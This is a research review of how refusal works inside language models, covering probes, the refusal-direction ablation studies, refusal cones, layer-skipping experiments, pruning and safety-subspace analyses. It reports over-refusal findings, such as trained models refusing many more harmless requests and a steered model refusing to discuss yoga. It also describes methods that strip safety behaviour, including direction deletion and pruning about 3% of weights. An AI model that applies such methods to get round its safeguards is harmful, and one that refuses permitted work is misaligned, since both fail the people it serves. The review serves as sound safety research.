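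Chat models mark the start of each assistant turn with a few special tokens called the assistant header. Zhang and colleagues inserted this header in the middle of harmful answers. They trained linear probes, simple classifiers that take a weighted sum of a model's activations, to tell harmful answers from harmless ones. Probes using activations at the inserted header were more than 99.5% accurate on held-out conversations, across several model families. Probes using activations at the most recent token of the answer were consistently less accurate.

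The header also changed what many models wrote. In one version of the method, the model writes a short continuation after the header, and if that continuation is a refusal, the system returns it and stops the answer. In the other version, the system uses only the probe to decide whether to stop. The table gives results for Gemma-2-9B-it after 500 tokens of a harmful answer, on four sets of harmful requests. "Recovery training" is the remedy from Qi and colleagues.

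| Test set | Unmodified model | Recovery training | Header inserted | Probe at header |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 0.4% | 58.1% | 90.8% | 100.0% |
| JailbreakBench | 0.0% | 56.0% | 85.0% | 100.0% |
| HEx-PHI | 1.3% | 47.0% | 79.2% | 99.7% |
| StrongREJECT | 0.0% | 61.3% | 93.6% | 100.0% |

The figures are refusal rates, but in the last column a "refusal" means that the classifier stopped the answer, regardless of what the model would have written. The probe's rate stayed close to 100% at depths of up to 2,500 tokens. Recovery training worked much better than no intervention, but its effect weakened with depth. The Gemma model trained this way still refused about 90% of the time after 100 tokens, so the training seems to have moved the point of failure deeper into the answer without removing it.

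The probe's success may come from the model's general understanding of text, which predates any safety training. Five hundred tokens of harmful text are not hard to identify, and separate safety classifiers that read the whole conversation caught between 91% and 99.6% of the same answers. The probe also shows only that information about harmfulness is present, not that the model uses it. In a DeepSeek model that had learned its reasoning from R1, the probe still scored near 100%, but inserting the header produced fewer refusals than in better-aligned models.

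Inserting the header is better evidence about behaviour, because it changes what the model does. But the header also puts the model back at the start of a turn, where safety training has its strongest effect. The result fits the account by Qi and colleagues quite well. Refusing is tied to the opening of an answer, although the information needed to refuse is available throughout. That information remained even after further training on harmful answers, when the probe still caught about 90% of them in Gemma-2.

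### Moving the decision later

*ShallowDefend* accepts that a short span steers the whole answer and tries to improve what that span contains. The model writes one line assessing the user's intent and one line stating its decision, then replies. In one version, reinforcement learning rewards the model when its decision matches the known nature of the conversation. The reward doesn't depend on the reply, except that there must be one.

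Over five sets of multi-turn attacks, in which a user approaches a harmful request gradually, training raised the average share of safe replies from 59.9% to 90.4% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and from 46.1% to 93.4% for Qwen3-8B. Instructing the models to use the format, without training them, raised it to 66.3% and 71.8%. But the trained models also refused far more harmless requests. On XSB, a test of over-refusal, the refusal rate rose from 30.0% to 54.4% for Llama and from 15.6% to 56.8% for Qwen. Much of the gain in safety may therefore come from the models refusing more often in general.

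*ShallowDefend* reports that training changed the probabilities throughout the assessment, and most of all near the decision. However, it scored the reply that the original chat model gave without the special format, and that reply contains no assessment or decision line. The "assessment phase" in the curve is the range of positions where the trained model would normally have been writing its assessment. The curve does show a change that extends past the first few tokens, but its height and length can't be compared directly with those in the 2024 study by Qi and colleagues, which scored harmful answers.

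When the researchers trained a model without the format's decision line, it became less safe on every test set, and less safe than the undefended model against attacks written by people. Leaving out the assessment reduced safety much less and mainly made the model's refusals less well calibrated. The researchers also tried writing the decision for the model. A decision to refuse made even the untrained models safe in every case, much as a refusal opening did for the base models in 2024. A decision to comply made the untrained models unsafe, but the trained ones stayed much safer, so training had affected the reply as well as the decision.

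The protection was still limited in depth. The researchers forced a refusal, then inserted the beginning of a harmful reply and let the model continue. Safety in the untrained models collapsed after a handful of tokens. It declined gradually in the trained Llama model, but the trained Qwen model was little safer than its untrained version once the harmful beginning was longer. This is discouraging for evaluative reasoning, because most of the protection came from the committed verdict and rather little from the written assessment before it.

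### When reasoning models settle on an answer

Reasoning models give a stronger test, since they may write hundreds of tokens before they answer. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, studied four open models: Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B. A linear probe on the activations at the first token of the reasoning predicted whether the model would eventually refuse. Given one case that ended in refusal and one that didn't, it picked out the refusal 84% to 95% of the time. The first token itself was almost useless as a predictor.

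Predicting a model's final answer early in its reasoning does not prove that the answer is already settled. To test this, Ri and colleagues cut the reasoning off at various points and sampled several final answers from each. After the first 20% of the reasoning, answers sampled from the same point nearly always agreed on whether to refuse, though settling early would be reasonable for an obvious request. About 74% of the apparent reversals in the reasoning came when the outcome was already fixed. Turning reasoning on changed the usual verdict for at most 30% of requests, and no model became better at both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones.

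*Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) reports that written reasoning causally influences refusal. The two results are compatible because this earlier study deliberately selected requests for which different reasoning led the same model to different outcomes, in order to find which sentences affect refusal. Reasoning can decide such cases even if most requests are settled almost immediately.

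Reasoning models can also lose an internal refusal signal that was present while they read the request. In *First Token Matters*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared models that had learned to reason from DeepSeek R1 with ordinary chat models from the same families. While the models processed a harmful request, activity along directions associated with refusal was similar in both groups. At the first token the models wrote, this activity stayed strong in the chat models but dropped sharply in the reasoning models, whose first token begins their written reasoning. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) found a later drop, in the last few tokens before the final answer, in reasoning models that did badly on safety tests. Better-aligned reasoning models such as Qwen3 showed little or no drop. The two studies measured the signal differently, so they may not be describing the same mechanism.

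Yang and colleagues also tested whether the early drop matters. Making the first token a safety-related word cut the attack success rate from 37.4% to 4.5% in the Llama-based model and from 49.2% to 20.1% in the smaller Qwen-based one. Adding the refusal signal to the activations at that position, without changing the words, cut the rates to 7.4% and 15.0%.

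## What switching off internal parts shows about where refusal sits

Probes can't show what refusal depends on, so researchers also change the activations while the model runs and see whether the answer changes. They can delete a signal, add one, or copy one from another run, and each method supports a different conclusion.

### Deleting, adding and copying activations

Most of this work begins with a difference in means. Researchers run a model on a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones, record the residual stream at one layer and one token position, and average it over each set. The refusal direction is the difference:

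r = (mean activation on harmful requests) − (mean activation on harmless requests)

Suppose the stream held only three numbers, with averages of (2, 5, 1) on harmful requests and (2, 1, 1) on harmless ones. Then r would be (0, 4, 0). The subtraction cancels whatever the two sets have in common but keeps every difference between them, including differences in subject or style unrelated to refusing, so r is only a candidate for the refusal direction until someone tests it.

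Directional ablation tests whether refusal depends on the direction r. If the model starts answering harmful requests and otherwise behaves as before, refusal depended on something along r. Adding r to the activations on a harmless request tests whether r is enough to cause a refusal. It can be enough only if the rest of the network is working, since later layers still have to turn the signal into words.

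Activation patching copies a whole activation instead of one direction. *SafeDepth* (Li and Harris, 2026), a study of language models that skip layers, applied it to a pair of requests. One asked for a tutorial to help developers find and repair authentication vulnerabilities, and the other for a tutorial to help attackers exploit them. Li and Harris copied the residual stream at layer 16, at the last token of the harmful request, into the same place in the harmless run. The model then said it couldn't provide tutorials, but still outlined how to repair the vulnerabilities. Copying the harmless run's own activation back into it changed nothing, and a random vector of the same length did not produce the refusal-like opening. These controls are important because any large disturbance can change what a model writes. This was only one pair of requests and the refusal was partial, but the copied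 activation did carry a tendency to refuse without carrying the harmful task.

Copying an activation from a refusing run into an answering one tests whether it is enough to cause refusal, while copying in the other direction tests whether the model can still refuse without it. The choice of layer also affects the result. The residual stream leaving the last layer directly determines the next token, so copying it copies the prediction. When Nguyen and colleagues patched the residual stream layer by layer in three model families, the effects were largest in late layers. At least part of that pattern probably comes from the method, not from where the models compute refusal.

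### One direction in thirteen models

The best-known result is from *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024). They studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion weights, from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama-2 and Llama-3 families. For each model they computed candidate directions from 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, then used separate instructions to choose one. Deleting the chosen direction had to suppress refusal and have little effect on the model's predictions for harmless requests, and adding it had to cause refusal. They excluded directions from the last fifth of the layers, where a deletion might only stop the model from writing the words that usually open a refusal.

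The unmodified models refused nearly all of 100 new harmful instructions. Deleting the direction at every layer and token lowered refusal rates and produced unsafe answers. Adding it at one layer made the models refuse harmless requests, and one Gemma model refused to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. Arditi and colleagues searched the answers for stock refusal phrases and also ran a safety classifier on them, because an answer can avoid those phrases and still be harmless, as when one modified model responded to a request about bombs with what looks like a recipe for bath bombs.

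They also tested a permanent version of the deletion, mathematically equivalent to the temporary one, on 159 harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark. The table shows the share of requests each model answered harmfully. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions placed before the conversation.

| Model | Unmodified | Direction deleted, usual system prompt | Direction deleted, no system prompt |
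|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 0.0% | 22.6% | 79.9% |
| Llama-2 13B | 0.5% | 6.9% | 61.0% |
| Llama-2 70B | 0.0% | 4.4% | 62.9% |
| Qwen 7B | 7.0% | 79.2% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 14B | 9.5% | 84.3% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 72B | 8.5% | 78.0% | 79.2% |

With its usual system prompt, which contains safety guidelines, the largest Llama-2 model gave harmful answers to very few requests, even though it could no longer represent the direction. Something else in the network must have been able to prevent harmful answers. The wording of the guidelines can't fully explain this, because the two smaller Qwen models still gave harmful answers to more than 75% of the requests when given the same system prompt. The direction is therefore necessary for most refusals in only some models and conditions.

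Deleting the direction did little other damage. On general tests of knowledge and reasoning, scores fell by less than one point on average, although Qwen 7B's mathematics score dropped from 48.1 to 41.8. But all 13 models lost between 1.0 and 5.9 points on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular misconceptions. Its questions cover conspiracies and stereotypes, which are close to the topics that models refuse to discuss, so the direction may affect more than outright refusal.

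These results give only limited support to the hypothesis that preference optimisation makes safety behaviour thin. Arditi and colleagues classify the Gemma and Llama models as aligned by preference optimisation, and the Qwen and Yi models as aligned by fine-tuning alone. They found a single direction that refusal depends on in both groups, so this dependence is not specific to preference optimisation. None of the 13 models was trained to give reasons before a safety decision, so the study did not test whether such training would give a different result.

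### More than one direction

Averaging produces one direction per layer and position, so it could miss others. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, used gradient descent to search for directions that have the right effects when added or deleted. They found whole cones of them. A cone of N dimensions consists of every mixture

r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ_N b_N

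where b₁ to b_N are perpendicular directions and no λ is negative. Every direction in the cone should control refusal. The search found cones with up to five dimensions in Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models, although the weakest directions in a cone became less effective as its dimensions increased. Larger Qwen models seemed to support more dimensions than smaller ones.

Perpendicular directions can still affect each other, because later layers combine what earlier layers write. When Wollschläger and colleagues deleted one direction, the model expressed a perpendicular one less strongly in later layers. They therefore looked for directions where deleting either one leaves the strength of the other unchanged at every layer, and found several. In Gemma 2 2B, deleting more of these independent directions together removed more refusals, and deleting four or more worked better than deleting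 the difference-in-means direction. Deleting several difference-in-means directions from different layers brought no such gain, which suggests that they are largely copies of one signal.

Deleting a single direction was often enough to produce a harmful answer, even when refusal involved several independent directions. The number of directions matters less than whether refusal needs all of them or any one of them. Suppose a harmful request puts two units along each of two perpendicular directions and the model needs a total of three to refuse. Deleting either direction leaves two, so the model answers, and the second direction only gives an attacker another target. In the earlier example of weapons and fraud, each kind of request had a direction that was enough by itself, so no single deletion could stop both kinds of refusal.

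The search is limited because Wollschläger and colleagues optimised every direction towards the same example answers, which they had generated with the help of the difference-in-means direction. Gradient descent might also find directions that change the model's behaviour when someone intervenes on them but that the model never uses itself. They partly addressed this second concern by showing that changing the text of a request could weaken one of the independent directions.

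Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, compared the directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of requests that were harmful, were incomplete, exceeded the model's abilities or treated it as human. The directions were clearly different, with typical cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular. Yet adding any one of them had much the same effect on how often the model refused. In Gemma-2-9B, every direction raised the refusal rate to at least 92% on harmful requests and 93% on harmless ones. The choice of direction mainly affected the wording of the refusals, such as whether the model gave a moral judgement or stressed that it was not human.

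Deletion showed a larger difference. On a test pool covering all the categories, deleting the direction computed from one set of safety requests stopped only 12.5% of refusals in Qwen, 14.1% in Llama and 1.8% in Gemma. Deleting a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 categories stopped 87.1%, 69.5% and 81.1%. Joad and colleagues also report that deleting the safety direction sharply reduced refusals of safety requests, while 30% to 50% of refusals in the other categories remained. That is hard to reconcile with the very small effects on the full pool, so the result for the mixed direction is more secure.

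Simple geometry could explain why the mixture works so much better. Suppose each category's direction combines a shared component and its own component in equal parts, with all the components perpendicular. Any two categories then have a similarity of 0.5, about what Joad and colleagues measured. Deleting one category's direction removes only half of the shared component. The average of 11 such directions consists mostly of the shared component, so deleting that average removes about 92% of the shared component. Real models are less regular, but the calculation shows how directions can differ while refusals still depend on a component they share.

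That common part also appears when models decline for reasons other than harm. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared harmful requests with requests whose answer nobody could know, matching each with an answerable request on the same topic. In six models, the directions for the two kinds of refusal had a similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they agreed most, and the differences emerged mainly in upper layers. Son and colleagues infer that a model first commits to refusing and then specifies why. These comparisons are correlational, but they suggest that the refusal direction partly represents declining in general.

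Deleting a late component can change how a model refuses without stopping it from refusing. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) split the refusal direction in Gemma-2-9B into two components, one with a detectable effect from layer 9 and the other from layer 20. When the researchers removed the later component at layer 31, the model warned that the request was dangerous instead of refusing in the first person. Counting refusals by phrases such as "I cannot" would misclassify some of those warnings as compliance.

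### Recognising harm without refusing

When deleting a direction stops a model from refusing, the model may no longer recognise that the request is harmful, or it may recognise the harm but not act on it. Arditi and colleagues left this open, noting that their direction might represent "harm" or "danger". According to *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found a direction for harmfulness at a token in the instruction and a separate direction for refusal at a token after the instruction. Interventions showed that one could change without the other, and some attacks suppressed refusal while the model still represented the request as harmful.

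In *Knowing without Acting*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction between a recognition axis and an execution axis. To isolate recognition, they switched off the attention heads most important for refusal and looked at what still separated harmful requests from harmless ones. In the early layers of Llama, Mistral and Qwen models, the two axes pointed in nearly opposite directions. In deep layers, their similarity was close to that of random vectors. Nguyen and colleagues cite this work as showing that models recognise harm and carry out refusal in different layers, but the angle between the two axes at each layer doesn't establish that. Wollschläger and colleagues also showed that a right angle doesn't prove independence.

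The interventions by Wu and colleagues only partly support the same conclusion. They pushed models along the recognition axis while the models read 100 ambiguous prompts. Llama interpreted 42% of the prompts as harmful but refused only about a tenth of those, and usually answered with a warning. Mistral and Qwen interpreted 74% and 96% as harmful and refused more than 93% of those. The Mistral and Qwen results are what one would expect if interpreting a prompt as harmful normally triggers refusal, but in Llama it usually did not.

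Li and Harris found the same gap between recognising harmful requests and refusing them, without adding or deleting a direction. A probe at layer 16 separated harmful requests from harmless ones with an AUROC of 0.946, meaning it ranked a random harmful request above a random harmless one 94.6% of the time. But for 62 of 200 harmful requests, the model's activations at layer 20 indicated danger and the model still gave a harmful answer.

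This fits the possibility, raised by Lazar's view of moral competence, that safety training adds only a small connection between understanding and conduct. But these experiments tested only the ability to recognise that a request is harmful, which is much simpler than weighing reasons for and against helping.

### How many heads and neurons?

Other researchers have looked for the smallest set of parts that matters for refusal. Besides the 50 attention heads and the 5% of neurons mentioned earlier, the review by Nguyen and colleagues cites a finding by Kazemi and colleagues that a single neuron is enough to bypass safety guardrails. These figures may differ because they measure different things. The set of parts that produces refusal can be much larger than the smallest set whose loss ends it, just as cutting one wire can stop a machine with hundreds of working parts.

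Even if 5% of neurons account for more than 90% of the causal effect, the other 95% may account for more than 10%, because shares measured this way needn't add up to 100%. In the four-layer example, any two layers were enough for a refusal, so either half of the layers would carry "100% of the effect". A small sufficient set may be one of several. To show that the rest of the network takes no part, researchers would have to switch off the rest and also check that no other set of the same size works.

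Some parts of a model suppress refusal. Nguyen and colleagues found an attention head in Llama-3.1-8B that did so under all three training methods they compared, though by different amounts. A search only for parts whose removal reduces refusal would miss this head.

In the smallest Qwen model, Arditi and colleagues picked the eight attention heads that wrote most strongly to the refusal direction on harmful requests. When a string of nonsense text added after the request made the model comply, these heads attended to the string instead of the request and wrote much less to the direction. This is good evidence that the eight heads help carry the signal from the request, at least for the one model and one string studied. Other heads and the MLPs may also contribute.

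### Which layers?

A small 2026 replication on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct tested whether refusal depends on a particular layer. It computed a direction at each layer from 297 harmful and 297 harmless requests, then tried three deletions on 100 harmful requests. Deleting the best layer's direction throughout the network stopped refusal in 97% of cases. Deleting each layer's own direction from that layer also stopped it in 97%, and in 98% when the best layer was left untouched. The replication concluded that refusal is repeated across layers and that no single layer is necessary.

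The results show only that refusal can be removed without changing the best layer, so an intact signal there is not enough to preserve it. Testing whether that layer is necessary requires disabling it alone. When the replication deleted directions at one layer at a time, deletion at the best layer most often turned a refusal into an answer. Sparing that layer may also have made little difference because deletion at the next layer could remove whatever the spared layer had written to the residual stream. The experiment covered one model and scored refusals by keyword, which produced errors. Before any intervention, all 15 responses to harmless requests that were scored as refusals were false alarms.

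Li and Harris tested layers more directly, using FlexiDepth, a version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that saves computation by letting tokens skip some of layers 17 to 32. On WildJailbreak, a collection of disguised harmful requests, the full model gave harmful answers 8.3% of the time and FlexiDepth 41.7%. Li and Harris then made FlexiDepth run one of the skipped layers for every token while processing the request.

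| Layer restored while reading the request | Harmful answers |
|---|---|
| None | 50.0% |
| 18 | 21.9% |
| 20 | 21.9% |
| 23 | 46.9% |
| 32 | 50.0% |

All the percentages are consistent with a sample of 32 requests, so the largest improvement may be a fall from 16 harmful answers to 7. A smaller sample would also explain why the starting rate differs from 41.7%. The result for layer 32 is less informative than it looks because no later layer uses its output, so running it during the request can affect little beyond the first token of the answer. Layer 23 is a better comparison because nine layers follow it. Restoring it helped with at most two requests.

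The timing of the restoration also mattered. Restoring layer 18 only while the model wrote its answer left the rate at 50.0%. In the larger test, restoring all the skipped layers while the model read the request reduced harmful answers from 41.7% to 9.6%, but restoring them while it wrote the answer reduced them only to 36.4%. This agrees with the evidence that refusal is often determined before the model writes much. However, restoring the layers during reading also raised refusals of harmless requests from 12.0% to 27.6%, so some of the improvement may come from the model refusing more requests of every kind.

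Removing whole layers permanently is too crude to locate refusal, because it damages far more than safety behaviour. ShortGPT, a compression method that Li and Harris included for comparison, removed 8 of the model's 32 layers. Harmful answers on WildJailbreak rose to 60.4%, but the model's score on school mathematics problems fell from 70.4% to 2.1%, and it refused 76.8% of harmless requests in one test.

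The results on layers and directions are compatible because refusal can be repeated across layers and still depend on one direction or a few, as in the four-layer example. The effect of a single layer depends on how much of the signal the other layers supply. The full network in the example can lose any one layer and still refuse, but once it has lost three, restoring any of them brings refusal back. FlexiDepth may resemble the weakened network, which would explain why one layer made so much difference there. When Li and Harris skipped a single later layer for requests that the model had been refusing, it gave a harmful answer in 6 combinations of request and layer and still refused in 170.

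### Parts that take over

Refusal can also survive a deletion because a later part of the network compensates for the lost one. Each layer reads the residual stream before writing to it, so a later layer can respond when an earlier layer's signal is missing. Suppose part A normally writes three units along the refusal direction, and part B writes three only when A writes none. If refusal needs two units, it survives the loss of either part but not of both. Unlike the layers in the four-layer example, which contribute all the time, B contributes only after A is removed, so a researcher who recorded activity on ordinary harmful requests would list A and overlook B.

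There is some evidence that refusal relies partly on backups. Joad and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Prakash and colleagues that found "hydra" features, which stay dormant unless someone suppresses earlier refusal features. If such backups are common, experiments that disable one part at a time will underestimate both how much that part normally contributes and how many parts can produce a refusal. Researchers can check for backups by measuring how the remaining parts change after each deletion, and by disabling parts in groups. Deleting a direction from every layer counters many backups at once because it also erases what they write along that direction, but it would miss a backup that used a different direction.

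## What the changes in the weights show

Most of the experiments above alter a model's activations while it runs, so they don't show what safety training did to the weights. To find out, researchers can subtract the weights before training from the weights after it, or set chosen weights to zero and see what the model can no longer do. Two studies from 2024 are the best-known evidence that refusal depends on a small part of the weights, separate from those that support the model's other abilities.

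### A change that acts mainly on unsafe requests

Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, built an artificial language in which they controlled what counted as unsafe. Each input paired a task with something to perform it on, much as "design" can go with "bicycle" or "bomb", and the combination determined whether the input was unsafe. They trained small transformers to carry out the tasks, then to answer unsafe inputs with a single "null" token. For the second step, they compared SFT, DPO and a form of unlearning that directly lowers the probability of unwanted answers. Where they could, they repeated the measurements on Llama-2 7B and Llama-3 8B.

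All three methods moved the activations for safe and unsafe inputs into separate clusters, and DPO and unlearning moved them further apart than SFT did. To explain the clusters, Jain and colleagues examined MLP weights in the last two layers, where the separation was strongest. If W is one of these weight matrices, ΔW is the change that safety training made to it. The outputs of ΔW lay mostly in directions that W barely used. They were also much larger for unsafe inputs than for safe ones, for which they were close to zero. For example, if W can only produce outputs of the form (a, 0), and ΔW adds (0, 3) for an unsafe input and (0, 0) for a safe one, then the second number marks the input as unsafe, and later computation can use it to produce a refusal.

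The measurements show that the layer gained an output it could not produce before. The study's abstract describes this as projecting unsafe inputs into the "null space" of the weights, which could be misread as the layer learning to ignore them.

Jain and colleagues also scaled the weight change ΔW by a factor α, giving weights W + αΔW. Raising α from 0 to 1 altered behaviour mainly on unsafe inputs. Raising it above 1 made the SFT model more resistant to attacks without reducing its performance on safe inputs. Some of DPO's advantage over SFT may therefore come from making a larger change of the same kind. Attacks succeeded when they produced activations similar to those of safe inputs, because ΔW then had little effect on them.

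A single null token is about the simplest refusal one could teach, so the artificial task may have led to a simple change in the weights. The Llama comparison has a different weakness, because the difference between pretrained and chat models includes everything the models learned in becoming assistants, not only safety behaviour.

### How many weights move

Jain and colleagues call the change minimal, but they did not count how many weights changed. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (2025) did, and found that the number varied widely. One Llama-3.1-8B model kept 81.4% of its weights unchanged through DPO, while two other models kept only 6.8% and 7.7%. The paper's main explanation is that few weights change when the training answers resemble what the model would already write, and most change when they don't. SFT followed the same pattern, with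 91.2% of weights unchanged in a model trained on selected answers of its own and 6.8% in one trained on unfamiliar answers. Some of these models were public releases that also differed in other ways, so the training data may not explain the whole difference.

Sasaki and Sato (2026), in *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization*, give a reason why DPO in particular might change few weights. They treat training as approximately linear and show that the update then depends on a small subset of the preference pairs. Within each pair, the gradients for the preferred and rejected answers partly cancel, so few weights change much. In their GPT-2 experiments, DPO interfered with other tasks up to 35 times less than SFT. These results support the idea that preference optimisation changes few weights. But in some runs DPO changed more than 90% of the weights, so the loss alone doesn't guarantee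 a sparse update, and counting the changed weights doesn't identify which of them refusal depends on.

### Pruning the weights that refusal needs

In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) pruned the Llama-2 chat models with 7 and 13 billion weights, which means they set some of the weights to zero. For each weight, they first estimated how much zeroing it would affect the model's refusals and, separately, its answers to ordinary instructions. They then pruned weights that ranked high for refusals but not for ordinary instructions.

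Pruning less than 3% of the weights raised the attack success rate from 0 to over 90%. Average accuracy on six general tests was 58% before pruning and stayed above 50% afterwards. A companion method removed ranks instead of individual weights. Ranks are simple patterns that add up to a weight matrix, and each one responds to one input direction and writes to one output direction. Removing fewer than 100 of the 4,096 ranks, about 2.5%, had a similar effect. In one case the model answered 71% of plainly worded harmful requests and its general accuracy did not fall.

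A small share of the weights or ranks can still be spread widely through the network. Three per cent of a 7-billion-weight model is about 200 million weights, and the method compared weights only within each row of each matrix, so it drew its candidates from every layer. A single rank can also involve every weight in its matrix. For example, a matrix in which every entry is 0.01 has a rank of one.

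How separate refusal was from general ability also depended on the method. When Wei and colleagues pruned the weights that mattered most for refusal without sparing those that mattered for ordinary instructions, accuracy fell to about 35%. Removing only the top-ranked pattern cut it to 38%. The 3% therefore leaves out the parts of the refusal mechanism that also serve other abilities, including some of the most important ones. The overlap was smaller in MLPs than in attention. The ability to recognise harm seemed to be widely spread, since linear probes on more than half of the model's 1,024 attention heads distinguished harmful instructions from harmless ones with over 95% accuracy.

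Wei and colleagues froze 67% of the weights, chosen for their importance to refusal, but this did little to protect the model. After it was trained on 100 ordinary examples, attacks still succeeded 89% of the time, compared with 94% when no weights were frozen. The researchers suggest that the training may have created new ways around the old refusal mechanism.

Later work also casts doubt on whether the region is a fixed feature of the model. *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* (2026) located safety regions using ten different datasets and measured their overlap as the number of shared weights divided by the number in any of the regions. The overlap ranged from 0.28 to 0.72, depending on the method and model. For one method on Llama-2-7B-Chat, excluding weights that also served general ability reduced it from 0.29 to 0.18. Those regions contained at most 1% of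 the weights, and two random sets of that size would overlap by about 0.005. The regions do seem to share a common core, but much of what any one study calls the safety region depends on the requests it used.

### Do other kinds of training use the same directions?

Pruning studies start from a finished model, whereas Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, studied how safety training changes the weights. They asked whether it moves the weights in directions that other kinds of training do not. Several defences assume that it does, and try to protect safety by keeping later updates away from those directions.

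The study covered five models: Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 2 7B, and Qwen 2.5 in sizes of 1.5, 3 and 7 billion weights. For each weight matrix, Ponkshe and colleagues computed

Δ_A = W_aligned − W_base

and broke it up by singular value decomposition, which writes any matrix as a product UΣVᵀ. The columns of V are input directions, the columns of U are the output directions they lead to, and Σ gives the strength of each connection. Keeping only the k strongest output directions, U_k, gives a candidate "safety subspace". The matrix P_k = U_k U_kᵀ then picks out the part of any other weight change, Δ_T, that lies in this subspace. The energy-kept ratio measures how large that part is:

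energy kept = ‖P_k Δ_T‖² / ‖Δ_T‖²

Here ‖·‖² is the sum of the squares of a matrix's entries. If an update has a length of 3 inside the subspace and 4 outside it, the ratio is 9/25, or 36%.

In the first experiment, they trained copies of each aligned model on 20,000 mathematics problems and other copies on 4,000 harmful answers. They then kept only the part of each update that lay in the candidate subspace. As controls, they used random directions from the same decomposition and directions from a random matrix. For useful and harmful updates alike, the energy kept was about the same in every case and rose with the number of directions, but the effect on behaviour differed. The table shows results when a quarter of the directions were kept, with the first control for comparison. Harmfulness is a grader's average score from 1 to 5.

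| Model | Measure | Before training | Random quarter | Strongest quarter | Whole update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Maths accuracy | 47% | 50% | 53% | 61% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Harmfulness | 1.55 | 1.66 | 1.80 | 2.09 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Maths accuracy | 13% | 16% | 21% | 36% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Harmfulness | 2.80 | 3.11 | 3.29 | 4.07 |
| Llama 2 7B | Maths accuracy | 20% | 23% | 24% | 30% |
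| Llama 2 7B | Harmfulness | 1.74 | 1.91 | 2.34 | 3.41 |

The strongest alignment directions made both mathematics training and harmful training more effective. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that almost any change along these directions has a large effect on behaviour, whatever its purpose. Llama 2 7B fits this conclusion less well than the other models. Its strongest quarter of directions produced 36% of the full rise in harmfulness, compared with 10% for a random quarter, whereas the gap for mathematics was smaller, at 40% and 30% of the full gain. Its alignment directions may therefore have had some special connection with safety.

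The second experiment reversed the operation by removing the part of the update that lay in the candidate subspace. The training data were 80% mathematics and 20% harmful answers. Harmfulness and mathematical ability dropped together, whereas harmfulness should have dropped faster if the subspace were specific to safety. Removing the strongest directions reduced accuracy more than removing random ones did, but reduced harmfulness by a similar amount.

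A safety subspace might still exist somewhere outside the strongest alignment directions. The third experiment therefore compared the main directions of different updates with each other. Let Q_A and Q_B contain the main output directions of two updates, k_A and k_B of them, enough to account for a chosen share of each update's energy. Then

overlap = ‖Q_Aᵀ Q_B‖² / min(k_A, k_B)

In two dimensions, suppose each update has one main direction, (1, 0) for the first and (0.8, 0.6) for the second. Their dot product is 1 × 0.8 + 0 × 0.6 = 0.8, and the overlap is its square, 0.64. Identical directions would give 1 and perpendicular ones 0. Random directions overlap by max(k_A, k_B)/d on average, where k_A and k_B are the numbers of main directions in the two updates and d is the number of dimensions. Here that average is 0.5, so 0.64 is only a little above chance. If the second update had two main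 directions, both the overlap and the chance level would be 1, whatever the first update looked like.

Alignment training and harmful training push safety in opposite directions, so if there were a dedicated safety subspace, their weight changes should overlap strongly. That pair did not overlap most in any of the five models; mathematics and harmful training did. Ponkshe and colleagues repeated the tests on base models they had trained only on safe answers, and there safety training overlapped more with mathematics training than with harmful training.

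That last result is weaker than it looks, because the safety training did not work very well. It lowered harmfulness from 4.27 to 3.54 in Llama 2 7B and from 4.13 to 3.41 in Llama 3.2 1B, so the update may have contained few safety-related changes to find. The official aligned versions were much safer, but their updates combine safety changes with everything else an assistant learns.

These measurements also differ from those of Jain and colleagues. With weight matrices in their usual layout, U describes only an update's output directions. Jain and colleagues found the sharpest contrast between safe and unsafe requests in the inputs the update responds to, which V describes. Two updates could share all their output directions and still act on different requests.

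As a further check, Ponkshe and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 1B for safety on 10,000 examples using only DPO, a preference optimisation method, and found the same pattern in the weights. This suggests that preference optimisation does not keep safety separate from other abilities. The study did not test whether training on reasons would mix safety more thoroughly with those abilities.

### How clouds can overlap and still be separable

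In the fourth experiment, Ponkshe and colleagues compared activations instead of weights. They ran 5,000 mathematics prompts and two sets of 5,000 harmful prompts through the models, then used the same formula to measure how much the main directions of the activations overlapped. The directions for mathematics prompts overlapped with those for harmful prompts more than expected by chance, and sometimes more than the directions for the two harmful sets overlapped with each other.

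This can be consistent with the evidence for a refusal direction, even though that evidence requires harmful and harmless requests to differ along a line. The overlap formula compares the axes along which activations vary most, and two groups can share those axes while differing along one where activations vary less.

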